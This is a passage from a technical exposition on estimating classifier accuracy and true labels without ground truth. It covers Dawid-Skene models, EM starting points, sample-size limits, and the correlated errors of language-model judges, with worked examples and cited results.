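The guarantee has two parts. If there are enough items, every entry of the estimated confusion matrices will be as close to the truth as we like. If those estimates are close enough, and there are also enough workers, a single pass of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. The remaining error in the confusion matrices is then within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method could achieve. The proof requires that:

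- every class and every worker actually appears in the data;
- each group's average confusion matrix is invertible, so that no class looks like a mixture of the others;
- within each group, the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one;
- for every pair of classes, some workers can tell them apart;
- no error probability is zero.

Individual workers can be worse than chance because the condition on correct labels applies only to group averages. If some error probabilities are zero, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing a small random share of the labels with random ones.

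The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. In the example, "close enough" means within 0.006 on every entry, which is less than the standard error of EM's own estimate of A's sensitivity, 0.016. The number of items required also grows with the thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how weakly the groups agree. Even if the unstated constant in the bound is 1, three classifiers like A, B and C would need about 10^19 items. Zhang and colleagues say their constants might be improvable.

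Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, object that some panels can never satisfy the one-coin version of the conditions, and they give an example where the method fails. In it, 50 workers each answer a quarter of 10,000 yes-or-no items. Two workers are right 95% of the time, two are wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 are right 51% of the time. Almost all the information comes from the first four workers, but their accuracies cancel out, so only the slight advantage of the other 46 indicates which pair is reliable. Ten passes of EM from the spectral start mislabelled 40% of the items, whereas a vote with the correct weights would mislabel 18%.

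Bonald and Combes's method mislabelled 19%. For each worker, it applies the three-classifier formula for g² to the most strongly correlated pair of other workers, then chooses the signs using the worker for whom they are clearest. It doesn't use EM, and they conclude that binary labels don't require it. But in an easier case, with half the workers at 65% accuracy and half guessing, ten passes of EM had an error of 22.8%, against 25.0% for their method. They also suggest starting EM from their estimates.

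### How often the start matters

Zhang and colleagues compared their spectral start with a majority-vote start on simulated and real data. The simulation had 100 workers and 1,000 two-class items, with sensitivities and specificities drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. When each worker labelled a fifth of the items, ten passes of EM gave an error rate of 7.64% from the spectral start and 7.65% from the majority vote, compared with 18.85% for majority voting alone. When each worker labelled half or all of the items, the two starts gave identical error rates to two decimal places. The spectral start converged in fewer passes.

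On five real crowdsourcing data sets, they ran EM to convergence:

| Data set | Items | Spectral start | Majority-vote start | Majority vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 10.09% | 11.11% | 24.07% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 7.12% | 7.12% | 10.31% |
| Document relevance | 19,033 | 29.80% | 30.02% | 34.86% |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 16.89% | 16.66% | 19.58% |
| Web search results | 2,665 | 15.86% | 15.74% | 26.93% |

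The two starts differed most in accuracy on the bird data, where the gap was about one item. On the dog and search-result data, the majority-vote start was ahead by two or three items. Replacing the vote with the Dawid-Skene model made a much bigger difference than changing EM's starting point.

These conditions favoured the majority vote. The simulated workers were right 60% of the time on average, and at least 20 labelled each item, so the vote was right on more than 80% of the items. Both starts were on the correct side of the valley and near the same peak. The start mattered in less favourable cases, such as Parisi and colleagues' barely competent programs and cartels, Bonald and Combes's cancelling experts, and the single answers of Rozza and colleagues' language models.

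The choice of model can matter more than the starting point, even on ordinary data. Bonald and Combes also ran ten passes of EM from a spectral start on the bird and textual-entailment data. Their error rates were 28% and 16%, compared with 10% and 7% for Zhang and colleagues and 24% and 10% for majority voting. Bonald and Combes removed workers with fewer than ten labels, but that can't explain the gap on the bird data, where every worker labelled all 108 items. The most likely reason is that their model gives each worker a single accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues estimate a full confusion matrix, which can represent a worker who regularly mistakes one species for the other.

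Running EM from both the majority vote and a spectral start takes little extra time. If the two runs agree, the starting point probably did not hurt the result, although all the sensible starts also agreed on Rozza and colleagues' collapsed three-model panels. If they disagree, the likelihood alone is not a reliable way to choose between them. A few dozen true labels would usually be enough, since it is easy to distinguish solutions with accuracies as far apart as 9% and 72%.

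## When classifiers barely agree

A good starting point for EM doesn't help when the classifiers' answers carry too little information. When classifiers are weak, the excess agreement used to estimate their accuracy can be smaller than the sampling error, even if their errors are independent and the model is otherwise correct.

### How many items the signal needs

The signal is the covariance of two classifiers' answers, p(1 − p)J_iJ_j. Parisi and colleagues give a formula for the variance of its estimate from n items. For weak classifiers and balanced classes, the standard error is about 0.25/√n and the signal is 0.25 J_iJ_j, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about J_iJ_j√n.

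Two classifiers that are each right on 70% of the items have Youden indices of 0.4. They agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the items, compared with 50% for two guessers. Their covariance is 0.04, which is ten times the sampling noise at about 3,900 items. If each classifier is right on only 55% of the items, they agree on 50.5%. Their covariance then only equals the noise at 10,000 items, and it takes a million items to reach ten times the noise.

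| Accuracy of both | Agreement | Covariance | Items for a tenfold margin | Same margin with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 770 | 280 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.04 | 3,900 | 625 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.01 | 62,500 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 50.5% | 0.0025 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is for an analyst who has the true labels and wants to show that one classifier does better than chance. The ratio is then J√n instead of J²√n, so an analyst without the labels needs 1/J² times as many items. That is about 6 times as many at 70% accuracy and 100 times as many at 55%.

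A better estimator would not remove the need for this many items. Bonald and Combes prove, for the one-coin model with balanced classes, that every method fails on some panels unless the number of items is of order 1/(α²a⁴ε²). Here ε is the error we are willing to accept in a classifier's Youden index, and α is the share of items each classifier labels. The quantity a measures how good a pair of other classifiers we can find for checking each classifier, and it equals J when all the classifiers have the same J. The fourth power of J in the table is therefore a property of the problem, not of the estimator. The α is squared because we can compare two classifiers only on items that both have labelled. In the textual-entailment data from the previous section, 164 workers labelled about 49 of the 800 items each. If the items had been handed out at random, two workers would share three of them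 on average.

The prevalence is even harder to estimate. With three classifiers, it has to be estimated from the third moment, which shrinks with the cube of J. When the classes are nearly balanced, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is roughly 0.25/(J³√n). Reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 6,000 items if the three classifiers are 70% accurate, and about 25 million if they are 55% accurate.

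### One near-guesser among three

A single weak classifier can make the estimates from a panel of three unreliable. The formula for g_A² contains the ratio cov(A,C)/cov(B,C), and if C is close to guessing, both covariances are small relative to their sampling error. If we replace C in the running example with a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.52, its covariance with each of A and B falls from 0.0672 to 0.0067. With 5,000 items the standard error is about 0.0035, so the covariance drops from about 20 standard errors to about 2.

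The true ratio of the two small covariances is 1. If sampling error pushes them apart by one standard error of their difference, a typical amount, the ratio becomes 1.7 or 0.58. Even if we knew the prevalence, A's estimated Youden index would then be 0.92 or 0.53, respectively, and B's would be the other value, although both are truly 0.7. The analyst would conclude that one classifier is much better than the other.

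C's estimate barely moves, because its formula divides by the large covariance between A and B. An estimated Youden index near zero for one of three classifiers is therefore a reliable sign that the estimates for the other two may be far off. EM does not help, because with three classifiers it gives the same answer as the formula whenever the formula's answer is valid. With a larger panel, the one-coin method of Zhang and colleagues can avoid the problem by estimating each classifier's accuracy using the pair of others that agree most strongly, much as Bonald and Combes do.

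### Enough classifiers for the labels, enough items for the accuracies

Estimating true labels and estimating classifier accuracies require different kinds of data. Once we know the accuracies, the only evidence about an item's true label is the classifiers' answers to that item, so adding more items doesn't help us infer it. More items do improve our estimate of a classifier's accuracy, because accuracy is a rate that we estimate by counting over items.

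One of the simulations by Bonald and Combes separates the two neatly. Fifty workers each label about a quarter of 10,000 yes-or-no items. One worker is always right, two are right 77.5% of the time, and the other 47 guess. After ten passes, EM estimated every worker's Youden index well, with a worst error of 0.044 on average. It still mislabelled 28.5% of the items. The correct weights would have mislabelled 28.4%, so EM was not at fault. On 42% of the items none of the three useful workers had answered, and a coin toss gets half of those wrong. (The majority vote mislabelled 44%.)

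Zhang and colleagues use a quantity D̄ to state how many classifiers are needed. For a given classifier and two classes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rows of its confusion matrix measures how differently it answers on the two classes. D̄ is the average over classifiers of this divergence times the share of items each one labels, for the pair of classes where that average is smallest. If the number of classifiers m is below 1/(4D̄), every method will mislabel at least a fixed share of the items in the worst case, however many items there are. If m exceeds 1/D̄ by a logarithmic factor and there are enough items, EM from a good starting point labels every item correctly with high probability.

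For a two-class, one-coin classifier with accuracy a, the divergence is (2a − 1) ln(a/(1 − a)). This is 0.34 at 70% accuracy and 0.02 at 55%, so 1/D̄ is about 3 classifiers at 70% and 50 at 55%. These values give only the order of magnitude of the number of classifiers needed. A majority vote that is right on 90% of the items needs 9 classifiers at 70% accuracy or about 163 at 55%.

Gao and Zhou describe how fast the errors disappear as a one-coin panel grows. Apart from a correction for near-perfect classifiers, their bound on the share of wrong labels is

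$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\, m\,\max\{\bar\nu,\; D\}\right)$$

where ν̄ is the average squared Youden index and D is the divergence above for a classifier of average accuracy. (An accuracy of 30% counts as 70% in that average, because one can reverse the answers.) D is the larger of the two when the classifiers are equally good. When a few are good and the rest guess, ν̄ is larger, and with 5 perfect classifiers among 400 it is 40 times D. They also prove lower bounds of the same exponential form, with worse constants: exp(−6mν̄) for weak panels and exp(−8mD) for strong ones, each times a fixed factor. A better algorithm could improve the constant in the exponent and nothing else.

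The product mν̄ is the sum of the squared Youden indices, ΣJ², and is a useful summary of a weak panel. With balanced classes, the best weighted vote is correct with probability of about Φ(√ΣJ²), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One hundred classifiers at 55% accuracy have ΣJ² = 1, which gives an accuracy of about 84%. We can estimate the sum without labels because the leading eigenvalue of the completed covariance matrix equals p(1 − p)ΣJ².

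For the accuracies, Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error in a row of a classifier's confusion matrix is of order 1/(πp_kn), up to a logarithm, and that no method can do better. Here π is the classifier's labelling rate and p_k is the share of class k, so πp_kn is the number of class-k items that the classifier labelled. The error is therefore about what we would get by counting with the true labels. This holds only if there are enough classifiers to recover those labels. The three in the running example are too few, so the standard error of A's sensitivity was 0.016 instead of 0.0067.

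Adding classifiers can thus reduce the number of items needed. In the example of a hundred classifiers at 55% accuracy, the majority vote of any 99 is right 84% of the time, so it can serve as a rough answer key for the remaining one. Comparing a classifier with that vote takes about 22,000 items to give a tenfold margin. Comparing two classifiers with each other takes a million, and comparing one with the true labels takes 10,000. A large panel also helped in simulations by Parisi and colleagues, where 100 classifiers labelled only 600 items. The most accurate classifier had the largest entry in the leading eigenvector in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest in more than 99%.

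Volunteers who label only a few items cause problems for every method. Bonald and Combes found in preliminary experiments that none of the algorithms could even match the majority vote consistently until they removed workers with fewer than ten labels.

### Rare classes

The number of positive items limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. If 1% of 5,000 items are positive, there are only 50 positives. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8, the standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 0.057, even if every true label is known. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.69 to 0.91, and halving its width would take 20,000 items.

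Without true labels the problem is much worse. If the prevalence in the running example fell from 40% to 1%, the factor p(1 − p) in the covariance would fall from 0.24 to 0.0099. The covariance of A and C would then be 0.0028, with a standard error of 0.0027, whereas at 40% it was twenty times its standard error. A unanimous "positive" would also be wrong more often than right, because all three classifiers would answer "positive" on about 55 items, of which only 25 would truly be positive.

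High specificity matters most here because it limits the false alarms that can obscure the 50 real cases. On the same 5,000 items, two classifiers that each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99 have a covariance of 0.0062, about 5.6 times its standard error.

Keeping only the items that at least one classifier labeled positive saves effort, but it violates the model's assumption that the classifiers' labels are independent given the true label. If A and B both labeled a kept item negative, C must have labeled it positive.

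### A few experts among many guessers

Classifiers can agree very little on average and still provide enough information to recover the true labels. Gao and Zhou, for example, analyse a panel of m classifiers in which k are perfect experts and the rest guess. The majority vote is reliable only if k is well above √m, because the guessers' votes mostly cancel but leave a random surplus of about √m votes on one side, which the experts must outweigh. If k grows more slowly than √m, the vote's error rate approaches one half as the panel grows.

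The Dawid-Skene estimate has no such threshold. Its error falls exponentially in k, because the model can identify the experts and ignore the other classifiers. With 100 items and 400 classifiers, 5 of them experts, the covariance between two experts is ten times the noise, while the largest chance covariance among the 79,800 pairs is only four or five times the noise.

Experts are rarely perfect, so suppose each of the five is right 70% of the time. The majority vote of all 400 classifiers is then right on 54% of the items, and the majority vote of the five experts alone on 84%. But the covariance of two experts is now only 0.16√n times the noise. With 400 items that is about 3, and the experts' agreement can't be distinguished from chance agreement among the guessers. With 4,000 items it is about 10, and the experts can be identified. Even then, the model gives each of the 395 guessers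 a small weight by chance, which reduces the gain in accuracy.

Gao and Zhou also describe a case, which they credit to Nihar Shah, where majority vote beats the model. Half the workers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the opposite. Suppose there are 100 workers and 10,000 items, 100 of them rare. The model estimates the second group's accuracy almost entirely from its guesses on the 9,900 common items, so it gives that group nearly no weight. On the rare items it then relies on the first group, which is guessing, and gets about 50 of them wrong. Majority vote would make about 5 mistakes across all 10,000 items. The model's extra errors are a small share of the total, but they fall on the rare items, which only the second group can label better than chance.

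### When most classifiers are worse than chance

Classifiers that are worse than chance are useful if we know to reverse their answers. To know this, we have to choose correctly between the solution and its mirror image, and the usual assumptions for making that choice can lead to different solutions.

If the classes are balanced and there are seven one-coin classifiers, four of which are right 30% of the time and three 90% of the time, the majority vote is right on 64% of the items. With the correct signs, the model reverses the four bad classifiers and labels 98% of the items correctly. The mirror solution fits equally well but labels only 2% correctly. An analyst who assumes that most classifiers are better than chance, as Parisi and colleagues suggest, will pick the mirror solution, because four of the seven classifiers are better than chance in it. Gao and Zhou instead assume that the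 average accuracy is above one half. The average here is 56%, so their assumption selects the correct solution.

If the average is below one half as well, both rules reverse every label, and more data only makes the result look more certain. If it is barely above one half, the sign is hard to determine. Bonald and Combes show that the number of items needed to determine it can grow as m/b², where b is the sum of all the Youden indices. They place the boundary between easy and hard cases at about b = √m, which is also roughly where the majority vote becomes reliable.

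### Low kappa as a reason to use the model

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, the protocol for labelling text with several language models, advises researchers to replace the majority vote with Dawid-Skene or a similar model when the language models agree poorly. The threshold is a kappa of 0.4 in three appendices, but 0.6 in the main text and a fourth appendix. The paper does not test this advice.

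With balanced classes and one-coin classifiers, the kappa of two classifiers is exactly J_iJ_j. A kappa of 0.4 therefore corresponds to two classifiers that are each 82% accurate, and plenty of respectable panels will fall below it. The more serious difficulty is that an average kappa doesn't show why agreement is low. Here are two panels of six classifiers with the same average:

| | Three at 90%, three guessing | All six at 68% |
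|---|---|---|
| Average kappa over the 15 pairs | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Kappa of individual pairs | 0.64 for three pairs, 0 for twelve | 0.128 for every pair |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 86% correct | 81% correct |
| Best weighted vote | 97% correct | 81% correct |

The advice is excellent for the first panel. In the second, equal weights are best, so the model can at most match the vote. In practice it will do slightly worse, because it treats chance differences in agreement as differences in skill. The standard error of each kappa is about 1/√n. With 400 items, the fifteen kappas in the second panel would scatter between roughly 0.03 and 0.23, and the model would weight the classifiers unequally as a result.

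The second panel needs a clearer question, better classifiers or more classifiers. The protocol includes a similar response, since a kappa below 0.4 also triggers human review or a redesign of the task. But it has no rule for choosing between the two responses. The researcher can decide from the table of pairwise kappas, which takes no extra work to print. A rare class can also cause low kappa, as with the two 90%-accurate annotators in the first section, and the remedy is then more positive items.

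The protocol recommends two model families by default, but two classifiers are too few to determine the Dawid-Skene model's parameters. One appendix calls for at least three raters. Researchers could reach three by counting each prompt as a separate rater, but two prompts to the same model are unlikely to produce independent errors.

The protocol's demonstration shows how little a low kappa can mean. Six language models each answered 20 times which of two business models is more likely to succeed, and their average kappa was 0.026. But there was only one item, so the true label never changed and the models' answers could not vary with it. Two models that each pick the first business 85% of the time, independently on each draw, will agree on 74.5% of the draws and have a kappa of 0, whether or not the first business is the better one. A footnote acknowledges that kappa is properly defined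 for distinct items, but its argument that different texts should produce at least as much disagreement doesn't follow. On a varied set of texts, competent models would agree more than chance predicts because the correct answer would change from one text to the next.

When the pairwise kappas show a few models agreeing strongly while the rest of the panel disagrees, the Dawid-Skene model will estimate that those few are the most accurate. That may be correct, but they could also agree because they are versions of the same model and make the same mistakes.

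## When classifiers share their mistakes

When classifiers make the same mistakes, the Dawid-Skene model overestimates their accuracy, and the covariance formula shows by how much. If we drop conditional independence, the covariance of two classifiers' answers becomes

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B) = p(1-p)\,J_AJ_B + p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0$$

where c_1 is the covariance of their answers among truly positive items and c_0 is the covariance among truly negative ones. Shared mistakes make both positive. An analyst without true labels observes only the total, and the model attributes all of it to the Youden indices.

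### Two copies among three classifiers

Suppose half the items are positive and three classifiers are each right on 70% of both classes. B is a copy of A, perhaps the same language model sold under another name, and C is independent of both. Every Youden index is 0.4, so C's covariance with A and with B is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. The covariance of A and B would also be 0.04 if they were independent. Because their answers are identical, it equals the variance of A's answers, 0.25. The three-classifier formulas then give

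$$g_A^2 = \frac{0.25 \times 0.04}{0.04} = 0.25, \qquad g_C^2 = \frac{0.04 \times 0.04}{0.25} = 0.0064$$

The third moment is zero, which correctly implies a prevalence of one half. Dividing each g by 0.5 gives Youden indices of 1 for A and B and 0.16 for C. The analyst concludes that the copies are 100% accurate and that C is 58% accurate. But C agrees with A 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the model has in effect treated A's answers as the true labels.

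More data does not help, because the covariances of ten million items would lead to the same estimates. A better search for the maximum would not help either, because "A is always right" is the maximum here and fits the counts exactly. In the running example, it was a stopping point of EM with a lower likelihood than the truth.

The model's labels are no worse than the majority vote's, since A and B outvote C every time, but its confidence is badly off because the posteriors are all 0 or 1 and 30% of them favor the wrong class. An analyst who knew that B was a copy of A would be 84% confident where A and C agree and undecided where they differ.

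### Partial overlap

Classifiers usually share only some of their mistakes. Suppose B copies A's answer on a random share of the items and answers independently, with the same 70% accuracy, on the rest:

| Share of items on which B copies A | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 66% |
| 25% | 80% | 63% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 58% |

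A little copying does disproportionate damage because the true signal is only 0.04, and copying on a tenth of the items adds 0.021 to it.

Shared mistakes also distort the estimates for strong classifiers. In the running example, A and B both miss 40 of the 2,000 positive items and both raise false alarms on 60 of the 3,000 negative ones. Suppose they were medical tests with a common weakness, so that both missed the same 120 positive items and raised false alarms on the same 180 negative ones, while each test's own sensitivity and specificity stayed unchanged. The formulas would then give A a sensitivity of 0.953 and a specificity of 0.853, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.8. A would appear to miss 4.7% of positive cases when it actually misses 10%. The error of 0.053 is more than three times the standard error of 0.016 at 5,000 items. With 50,000 items, the standard error would shrink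 to 0.005 but the error would stay the same.

The effect is just as visible in real data. Chen and colleagues give the pattern counts for 1,000 texts that three language models labelled as toxic or not, together with labels that experts settled. They do not fit the Dawid-Skene model, but we can put their counts straight into the formulas:

| | Estimated from the three models' answers | Measured against the experts |
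|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are toxic | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4: sensitivity / specificity | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo: sensitivity / specificity | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| Claude-2: sensitivity / specificity | 0.43 / 0.89 | 0.35 / 0.86 |

The gap in prevalence is far larger than the sampling error of about 4 percentage points. It comes mostly from toxic texts that all three classifiers missed. All three labelled 348 texts as harmless, and about 92 of those were toxic. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have jointly missed about 30. The fitted parameters imply that only one of the 348 was toxic, so the fitted model's most confident estimates are for the texts where the classifiers share mistakes.

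### Nine language-model judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a larger and newer panel departs from independence. The nine judges came from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the main task, each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators.

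For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, coding a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this average into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, so even a very large panel of similar judges would be worth fewer than three votes.

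All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, where independence predicts less than one item in total. When the judges were unanimous they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against a predicted 0.02%. Kohli repeated the exercise on two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses:

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy if judges were independent | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
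|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene scores 1.3 points below the majority vote on the main task and 0.8 above it on AlphaNLI, so it makes little difference to label accuracy. Its estimates of the judges' accuracy are the greater worry. Kohli does not report them, but the covariance formula gives a sense of how far off they could be. Three judges who are each 70% accurate on a balanced two-class task, with an error correlation of 0.39, would appear to be 85% accurate.

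Choosing judges from different companies reduced the average error correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer to 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements over the correct label. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000. Overuse of "contradiction" accounts for half of the confusions on the items that all nine judges got wrong, possibly because the judges define the word more broadly than the annotators did. But the panel was worth even fewer independent votes on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

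### A verdict reversed

Shared errors can also make the estimated labels less accurate, even when the analyst knows every judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges and balanced classes. Judges 1 and 3 usually give the same answer, and both are worse than chance. Judge 1 answers "positive" on 28% of positive items and 92% of negative ones, and Judge 3 does so on 25% and 98%. Judge 2 answers "positive" on 38% of positive items and 3% of negative ones.

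Suppose judge 1 answers "negative" and the other two answer "positive". If we assume independence, we multiply three likelihood ratios. Judge 1's answer favours the positive class by a factor of 8.5, judge 2's favours it by 13.8, and judge 3's counts against it by 3.8. This gives a posterior probability of 0.968 that the item is positive. But this combination of answers occurs on 0.48% of negative items and only 0.02% of positive ones, so the correct posterior is 0.038.

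This combination is rare, occurring in about one item in 400. The independence assumption reverses the best verdict on three of the eight patterns. Those three patterns together cover 4.5% of items, and the reversals raise the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

This panel is unusual because two of its judges do worse than chance, but Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a result for judges who are all better than chance. Suppose that in a very large panel, 30% of the judges answer "positive" on a typical negative item. On four out of five positive items, 90% of the judges answer "positive", and on the fifth only 10% do. Each judge has a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.7. An analyst who assumes the judges are independent will label every item with 10% positive votes as negative, and so will get a fifth of the positive items wrong however many judges join. An analyst who knew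 how the judges' errors were correlated would label those items positive, because 10% is too few positive votes for a negative item.

### Cartels

In the cartels described by Parisi and colleagues, classifiers share mistakes because they follow a target of their own instead of the truth. The covariance of two classifiers outside the cartel is still p(1 − p)J_iJ_j. If the target has the same share of positives as the truth, the same formula holds for two cartel members, with their Youden indices measured against the target. For one classifier outside the cartel and one member, the member's index is again measured against the target, and the product is also multiplied by the target's Youden index against the truth.

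If the target is unrelated to the truth, that last factor is zero and the covariance matrix splits into two blocks. One list of g values cannot reproduce both blocks, so the off-diagonal entries match a rank-two matrix instead of a rank-one matrix. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that k independent cartels would produce rank k + 1.

An analyst can look for shared mistakes without labels by checking how much of the matrix its largest component accounts for. In the real data sets where the 33 programs' errors were nearly independent, it accounted for more than 80%. Where the typical program was barely better than chance, the two largest components averaged 51% and 15%, even though nobody had planted a cartel in those data. The matrix also doesn't show which component reflects the truth, so the analyst has to assume that the honest classifiers carry more weight.

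### Difficult items and specialists

Classifiers can make the same mistakes without copying each other or having anything in common, because some items are harder than others. Suppose three classifiers are 90% accurate on the easy half of the items and guess on the other half, so they are 70% accurate overall. Their errors are independent on any given item, but across the whole collection an error by one makes an error by another more likely, because it suggests that the item is hard. This adds covariance equal to the variance of accuracy across items, which is 0.2² = 0.04. Without this effect, the covariance between two classifiers' votes would be 0.04, so it doubles, and the formulas give an accuracy of 78% for all three instead of 70%.

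Several models represent item difficulty explicitly. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each item a number that multiplies every classifier's ability, so that on the hardest items every classifier's answer is a random guess. Gao and Zhou describe a related model with a confusion matrix for each worker and a confusion vector for each item. These models need one or more extra parameters for every item, which must be estimated from that item's few answers, so they depend heavily on priors or similar constraints.

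Difficulty of this kind, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed on each item, accounts for only 6.8% of the gap Kohli found between the predicted 94% and the actual 72%. That figure may understate the role of difficulty, since items that are hard for people need not be hard for language models. But even if all nine judges had guessed at random among the three labels on all 1,000 items, they would all have been wrong on only about 26. They were all wrong on 51, so some items must have led the judges towards the same wrong answer.

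In Nihar Shah's example, half the workers are skilled on common items and the other half on rare ones. Workers from different groups are never skilled on the same item, so the covariance of their answers is zero. The covariance matrix splits into two blocks, as it does with a cartel, although all the workers are honest. The Dawid-Skene model can represent only one block, so it treats the rare-item specialists as guessers. Gao and Zhou consider large data sets in which the number of rare items is about the square root of the total and there are far fewer workers than items. They prove that the model then has at least a 30% chance of an error equivalent to mislabelling an eighth of the rare items, whereas the majority vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of workers. Gao and Zhou suggest adding a hidden type for each worker and updating it in the E-step, but they leave open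 whether that would come with any guarantee.

### Testing the fit

With four or more classifiers, an analyst has more statistics than are needed to estimate the model's parameters and can use the extra ones to check the model. If a fourth classifier, D, with 70% accuracy and independent errors, is added to the copied pair A and B and to C, the model implies that cov(A,B) × cov(C,D) equals cov(A,C) × cov(B,D). The actual products are 0.01 and 0.0016, and a few hundred items would reveal the difference. If B copied A on only 10% of the items, the excess covariance would be about three standard errors at 5,000 items and about one at 500. Many panels of language models label only a few hundred items, so the test could miss this much copying.

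Balasubramanian and colleagues also recommend checking for correlations that remain between judges after allowing for uncertainty about the labels, and comparing how models with and without dependence between judges perform on held-out items. Kohli's effective number of votes can't replace these checks, because calculating it requires true labels to identify the errors.

These tests look for pairs or groups that agree more than the rest of the panel, so they miss a mistake that the whole panel shares. Suppose every judge responds to the length of a text instead of its quality. Length matches the truth on 80% of the items, and each judge follows length 90% of the time, independently of the others. The Dawid-Skene model fits these answers perfectly, with length as the hidden class, so the tests would find no problem even with a hundred judges. The model estimates each judge's accuracy at 90%,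 but their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

### Modelling the dependence

If a test shows dependence, the analyst can try to model it. The simplest fix is to remove a duplicate. Dropping B from the panel of A, B, C and D leaves three independent classifiers, and the formulas recover their accuracies. This works for copies, but less well when all the classifiers are slightly dependent on one another.

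Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. For an item of class y, the probability of the answers x is

$$P(x \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}x_j + \sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}x_jx_k\Big)$$

The number h_j sets how readily judge j answers "positive", and W_jk is the coupling between judges j and k. A positive coupling makes them more likely to answer "positive" together. When every coupling is zero, the model is the ordinary Dawid-Skene model. If the couplings are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights account for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ by class, whether particular pairs agree is also evidence about the true class.

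They fitted both versions without labels, using an approximate form of EM, to the verdicts of six language-model judges. Accuracy averaged over 20 trials was:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both classes | Ising, couplings differ by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
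| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These large gains count against Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around correlated judges. The effective number of votes depends only on the average correlation, so it leaves out any information in the pattern of dependence. Kohli did try weights based on the correlations, estimated using true labels. These weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

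The more flexible model needs more judges. If both classes share the same couplings, the Ising model has 10 unknowns for three judges, but the data provide only 7 free numbers. With four judges, there are 15 of each. If the couplings differ by class, the numbers first match at five judges, with 31 of each. The three-judge example above therefore works only if the couplings are already known, because they cannot be learned from three judges' answers. With six judges, the data provide more free numbers than the model has unknowns, but this does not guarantee that the parameters are identifiable. Balasubramanian and colleagues' theorems also concern the ideal rule under known parameters, and they have not yet extended them to the approximate fitting procedure.

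Other models explain the dependence with extra hidden variables. In 2016, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues proposed a hierarchical model in which each group of classifiers depends on the true label through its own hidden variable, and these variables are independent given the true label. Each group then acts like a single classifier in the ordinary model, so the hierarchical model needs at least three groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues doubt that this suits language models, whose training data and designs overlap without forming separate groups. Kohli's finding that the strongest correlations are between models from different companies supports this doubt.

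CARE, which uses Dawid-Skene as a baseline, models hidden factors that influence several judges at once. Kohli cites a reduction in aggregation error of up to 25% for it, but argues that CARE must hit the same limit, since judges from one family are barely more correlated than judges from different families. Kohli did not run CARE, and the argument is weak, because a hidden factor such as a preference for long answers can be shared by judges from different companies. The harder problem for any such model is deciding which hidden variable is the truth, and in the example of judges who respond to length, this cannot be determined from the answers alone.

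### Bounds without independence

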